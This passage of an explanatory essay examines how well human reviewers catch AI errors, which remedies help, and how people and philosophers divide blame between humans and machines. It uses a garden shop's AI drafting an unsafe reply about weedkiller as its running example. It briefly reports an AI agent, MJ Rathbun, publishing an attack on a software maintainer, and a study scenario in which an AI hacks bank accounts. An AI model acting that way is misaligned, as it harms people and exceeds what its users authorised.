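The example assumes that the employee catches a smaller share of errors when they are rarer. In the 1993 experiment, steady reliability made people less alert, which gives some reason to expect this, but other tasks show that it is not inevitable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which an AI for reading lung tissue was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists adopted wrong advice that did harm in only 12 readings. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study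 missed two-thirds of the errors, although 22% of their drafts contained one. The pathologists could see the tissue and judge it independently, which may matter more than how often the AI is wrong.

### Which remedies work

**Reminders and a second reviewer** are the simplest remedies, but neither helped in a second experiment in Skitka's report, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Students followed wrong recommendations and made errors of omission about as often with a partner as without one. Putting the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no difference either, nor did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did not reduce errors of omission, but it did reduce the number of wrong recommendations they followed. Students with this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84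 after ordinary training.

Holding people accountable for checking automated work has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference to how well they did. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment, students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. Putting the employee's name under every reply might therefore help, but the shop shouldn't count on it.

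Reviewers can trust an AI's explanation as well as its answer. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and images showing what the AI had based its advice on did not remove the harm. Sources were more useful in Chanda and colleagues' study, where doctors corrected far more of their own errors when a source seemed to support the AI's answer. A source helps if the reviewer can tell when it doesn't support the claim. For the shop, linking to the weedkiller's label would be safer than having the software explain why the product is harmless.

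**Forced delay** has some support as part of a broader approach. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Extra time may not be enough by itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. If the shop locked the "approve" button for 30 seconds, the employee might or might not use the time to check the label.

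**Planted errors** address the rarity of real errors by giving the person checking more to find. Airport scanners similarly add images of fake weapons to pictures of real luggage. If the shop put two false drafts a day among 200 that were 0.2% harmful, the employee would see errors six times as often. The software would have to block the false drafts if she approved them. Laboratory research gives some reason to expect that she would become more alert, because people who have seen an automated aid fail tend to rely on it less. Biro and colleagues planted errors only to test their doctors, so their study can't show whether the doctors would have improved after learning what they had missed.

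Planted errors would let the shop measure how careful she was, even if they didn't make her more careful. After 25 working days, the shop would have results for 50 of them. If she had caught 15, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 19% and 44%. At an error rate of 0.2%, the software would take 125 working days to produce 50 real errors, and the shop might never hear about those she missed.

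### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks these weaknesses undermine a whole type of law. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help officials assess risk in child welfare cases. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, and that by assuming they can, the policies permit agencies to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

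Having an official oversee an agency's algorithm gives the public a false sense of security. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official for failing to intervene, though the official may have had little chance to do so. In a 2025 comment about automated bans on Gmail accounts, summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Green points out that overseers have many cases and tight schedules.

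Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan through a democratic process.

The best reply is that imperfect checking still prevents harm. Green concedes that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Review greatly improved speech-recognition notes, and even the shop's weaker reviewer stops 1.2 harmful replies a day when 2% of the drafts are harmful. If the law stopped requiring a reviewer and the shop kept using the software, customers would be worse off.

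This reply assumes that the shop would use the software either way. Green's concern is that having a reviewer makes the software acceptable. Suppose the owner would never have let software with a 2% error rate answer customers unsupervised, but agreed once he had an employee to approve each draft. Her presence then leads to 2.8 harmful replies a day that the software would not otherwise have sent. Whether she makes customers safer depends on what the shop would have done without her and how many mistakes its staff would have made writing the replies themselves.

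Green's most persuasive point is therefore about who should have to produce the evidence. A democratic vote would be absurd for a garden shop, but before relying on his employee to make the software safe, the owner could reasonably have to show that she catches errors. The European Commission's standard of review does not require this. A knowledgeable reviewer who read every draft conscientiously could meet it while catching only 30% of the errors.

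## How people and philosophers divide blame between a person and a machine

People who miss a machine's errors often do so for predictable reasons, but anyone harmed will still want to know whom to blame. In experiments, whom participants blame depends on who made the mistake, who chose the harmful act and whom the questionnaire allows them to blame. Philosophers disagree too, and when somebody approves a harmful post after five seconds, who is to blame depends on the theory.

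### When a driver and a car both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a paper published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, either a human or a machine drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake.

When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed the one at fault about equally whether it was the human or the machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In the second study, 382 people judged cars with shared control. They rated blame and causal responsibility, and the machine's rating combined the car and its manufacturer. When a car failed to avoid the pedestrian under human supervision, the machine's rating averaged 59.5, and the published figures imply about 70 for the supervisor. When a car made the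 same mistake with no human driver, the machine's rating was 75.6, so having a supervisor lowered it by about 16 points.

This difference between human and machine disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. But if the main result applies to text, people would blame the garden shop's software supplier less for the false reply about weedkiller because an employee had approved it.

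AI drew blame away from a person in an experiment on text messages. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had students text with a partner to try to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and, in some conversations, refused to agree. Students who used an ordinary messaging app held the partner 83.5% responsible for the failure, while those whose app suggested AI-written replies held the partner 64.0% responsible. The difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is fairly large, but each group had only 24 students.

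The partner sent none of the suggested replies, so the students were making allowances for AI help that the partner had not used. The questionnaire may have caused part of the effect, because only students with the AI app could assign a share to "AI". They assigned it about 16% on average, though a few students account for much of that.

### People who approve, follow or delegate

Working with an AI system can also increase a person's share of the blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 1,801 people divided responsibility for a bank team's mistakes between its two members. A human paired with an AI system received 7 to 14 points more, out of 100, than a human paired with a human colleague. In the first experiment, participants imagined being on the team and assigned themselves 47.8 points if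 their partner was an AI system and 40.8 if it was a human colleague.

Participants saw the AI system as less free to make its own choices, which seems to explain part of the effect. The stories did not reveal which team member had made the mistake, so the experiments show whom people suspect when they don't know. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which makes chance findings more likely.

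People who follow advice shift some of the responsibility to the adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured this shift for people who had behaved selfishly. A human adviser's responsibility score was 37.8 when people had followed the advice and 15.9 when they had acted against it. An AI adviser's score was 35.7 when people had followed its advice. Whether people followed the advice therefore affected the score about ten times as much as whether it came from a human or an AI. By analogy, the shop's employee could expect some leniency for approving what the software proposed, nearly as much as if a colleague had proposed it.

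When people judge harm done by AI agents, they pay a lot of attention to who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about a case in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had only told it to make money, the average blame ratings were 73.7 out of 100 for the AI and 49.7 for the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, they were 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. About 55 people judged each version. When a later experiment added a developer who had skipped safety tests, people blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before.

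If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth about never ordering the article, the operator is in a similar position to the user who asked only for money. People would then probably blame the agent more than the operator, although the agent cannot compensate anyone.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible supervisors feel when software limits their choices. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose an action whenever it got into trouble. Software limited some of them to one or two of the six possible actions. In the final round, every action led to a crash. People with one action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. People with two felt about as responsible as people with six.

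Those with one action could also reject it, but rejecting it could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. The shop's employee has a real choice in one respect, because rejecting a bad draft would protect the dog. She may therefore feel fully responsible for a reply she had no time to check.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments are sorted by how clear the fault was. In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether the offender was human or machine. Awad and colleagues found the same when only one driver had made a mistake. The human tended to get more of the blame when both parties had done wrong, as in the crashes with two mistakes and the hacking that a user ordered, or when nobody knew who was at fault, as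 in the bank case.

The lifeboat experiment does not fit this pattern, since the partner was plainly the one refusing to agree. The form of the question may matter more there. Students had to divide 100% between the parties, so anything they gave to the AI reduced someone else's share. Carro and Lagnado asked for a separate score for each party, so their participants could blame both the user and the AI heavily.

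Courts do not let jurors assign any fault to an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes instead. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in fictional cases of accidental harm, and about 36% of them gave the AI system some of the fault. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript began with identical percentages and ended with very different ones.

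| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised everybody's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One blamed the victim and the user more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the victim's share of the fault, these answers would produce awards of $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000.

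Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the analysed answers. In 71 of these, the victim or the user then received a larger share, and the company did not take over all of the AI's blame. If raising everybody's share in proportion counts as neutral, the number falls to 26 out of 95. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group answered twice without the instruction.

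### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The people in these experiments could be wrong about who is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. An ordinary machine behaves as its manufacturer designed it to, so the manufacturer answers for a bad design and the operator for misuse. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour through experience, so neither can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover everything they do.

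The false reply about weedkiller is a poor example of this gap. Nobody at the shop could have predicted that exact sentence, but the owner could easily have predicted that the software would sometimes be wrong about safety. The correct answer was also on the product label. People are often responsible for harm they could foresee only in general terms, as when someone lets an aggressive dog run loose without knowing whom it will bite.

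Matthias's argument is more persuasive when the kind of harm is new, as it was when MJ Rathbun attacked a maintainer. But such a responsibility gap tends to shrink as people learn from these incidents.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns of the opposite danger, that somebody with little control will take too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

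One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to two junior pilots who were more used to monitoring Airbus planes than flying them by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. At one point the nose was so high that the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

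According to Elish, American news reports focused on the pilots, although the official investigation also criticised their training and the way the plane's systems presented information. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

A Paris appeals court took a different view in May 2026, when it found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, but prosecutors appealed. Both companies said they would appeal the new verdict.

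The pilots do seem to have made at least one mistake, since even Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Her concept is a good warning against blaming an operator more than their control justifies, but it doesn't show how much blame they deserve.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display suggested it had given none. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, because the technicians could not see the fault. The shop's employee is easier to blame than a Therac-25 technician, because the false claim was on her screen. Her manager had given her five seconds to check it, but he could leave that out and truthfully say that she had looked at it and approved it.

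### Whether the employee had meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven would not treat her click as proof of control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions for control of a system, which includes the people as well as the software. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

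Changing a fact can show whether the shop meets the tracking condition. Suppose the weedkiller's label says on Monday that it is harmless to dogs, and a new label on Tuesday says that it is poisonous. If the software writes the same reply on both days and the employee approves it both times, the shop is not responding to the fact that matters most, so it fails the tracking condition despite the human approval. It also fails the tracing condition if the employee doesn't know how often the software invents safety claims and the owner has never asked.

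A shop could meet both conditions without having anyone approve each reply. For example, an owner who understood the software's weaknesses could let it answer questions about opening hours and have it send every question about poison to trained staff. The theory is therefore useful for judging how someone has organised the work, but less useful for dividing blame after a failure, because it can show that nobody understood the system but not whose job it was to understand it.

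*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) applies a related test to academics who use AI to review papers. A reviewer can properly adopt a criticism written by AI if she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. The shop's employee fails this test, but that doesn't excuse her, since a person may be at fault for approving a safety claim she cannot defend.

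### Sceptics about the gap

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a troubling responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold others responsible in several ways, and that these practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology. After the dog falls ill, its owner can demand an explanation from the employee and payment from the shop, and the shop can have the supplier correct the software. On this view, responsibility can remain even when one kind of blame has no obvious target.

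In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who believe in such gaps, where nobody deserves blame for what a machine does, have not made clear when they arise or shown why they would matter. The law can make a company pay for harm whether or not anyone deserves blame, which gives it a reason to be careful. This addresses the common worry that companies will be careless if nobody deserves blame for what their machines do.

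The sceptics are persuasive about the shop, where several people could have acted differently, but less so about what victims want. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for what a machine did but there is no suitable person to punish. He worried that they might then punish an unsuitable one. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gives this worry some support, because the blame that participants could no longer place on the AI often went to the user or the victim.

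### The earlier fault

Another approach is to accept that a person could do little at the last moment and consider what somebody did before that. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it is because he failed to read the journals earlier.

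The shop's owner made a similar mistake if he set a pace of five seconds a draft without finding out whether anyone could check a safety claim in that time. The employee's share of the blame depends on how she came to have the job. If she assured him that she could check 200 drafts in 17 minutes, knowing she couldn't, she is partly at fault for accepting the task. If she objected and he told her to carry on or leave, she is much less to blame. A person who runs her own account and sets herself the same pace is solely responsible for that pace.

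If the fault lies in making the rule, two shop owners who use the same five-second rule are equally to blame, even if a dog falls ill at only one shop and only that owner has to pay a vet's bill. This is awkward because most people would probably be angrier with that owner, although it is hard to say what he did worse.

Tracing blame back to earlier decisions also needs a limit, because nearly every harm has some earlier decision behind it. The owner may have bought the software because his competitors had, and the supplier may have released it early because investors were impatient. It is reasonable to blame someone for an earlier decision only if they could have foreseen this kind of harm at the time and had a realistic alternative.

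### Who should pay, and who deserves blame

The disagreement persists partly because the usual reasons for holding somebody responsible point to different people.

| Question | Who it points to in the shop's case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled this reply? | The employee | She could have pressed "reject" |
| Who could know how reliable the drafts were? | The supplier and the owner | They could have counted errors across thousands of replies |
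| Who benefits from the speed? | The owner and the supplier | He saves hours of wages, and it sells the software |
| Who could most easily have prevented the harm? | The owner or the supplier | Either could have held back replies about pets until somebody had opened the label |

Blame normally requires both control and knowledge. The employee controlled the reply but knew little about the software, while the supplier knew the software but never saw the reply. The owner has the most to answer for in what can look like a responsibility gap, because he could have given the employee the missing knowledge by testing the drafts and sharing the results.

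People can profit from an activity without being able to prevent the harm it does, so benefit is a poor reason to blame them. It is a better reason to make them pay for the harm, even without proof of carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the classic argument for such strict liability in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He pointed out that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas an injured person may have to bear the whole loss alone. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning also fits most companies that train or deploy AI.

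No US state has reportedly enacted strict liability for AI products, but new EU rules will impose it on products released on or after December 9, 2026. Claimants will still have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they might help the owner of a sick dog but would not help someone like Shambaugh, whose complaint was about his reputation.

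Nguyen and colleagues also discuss treating an AI system like an employee, so that the company deploying it takes on the AI's whole share of the fault. In the case of the leaked manuscript, this would have protected the victim from having their share raised to 25%, as one participant did. The comparison is imperfect, as it is for MJ Rathbun's operator, because an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong.

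A narrower proposal would let victims recover their full award from any party that deployed or used generative AI carelessly, even if others were also at fault. This would not be strict liability, because the victim would still have to prove carelessness. In the Tesla case, by contrast, the company owes only its 33% of the compensation. Nguyen and colleagues found that their participants rarely moved a party's fault across a threshold that decided who paid. This is some evidence against a worry some lawyers might have, that jurors would change their view of the facts once they knew how much money depended on it.

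Strict liability has drawbacks too. A small shop might give up useful software rather than risk a claim it couldn't afford, and a shop with cheap insurance might pay claims without improving its checks. Strict liability also wouldn't protect the employee from unfair blame, because the shop could pay the vet's bill in full and then dismiss her for pressing "approve".
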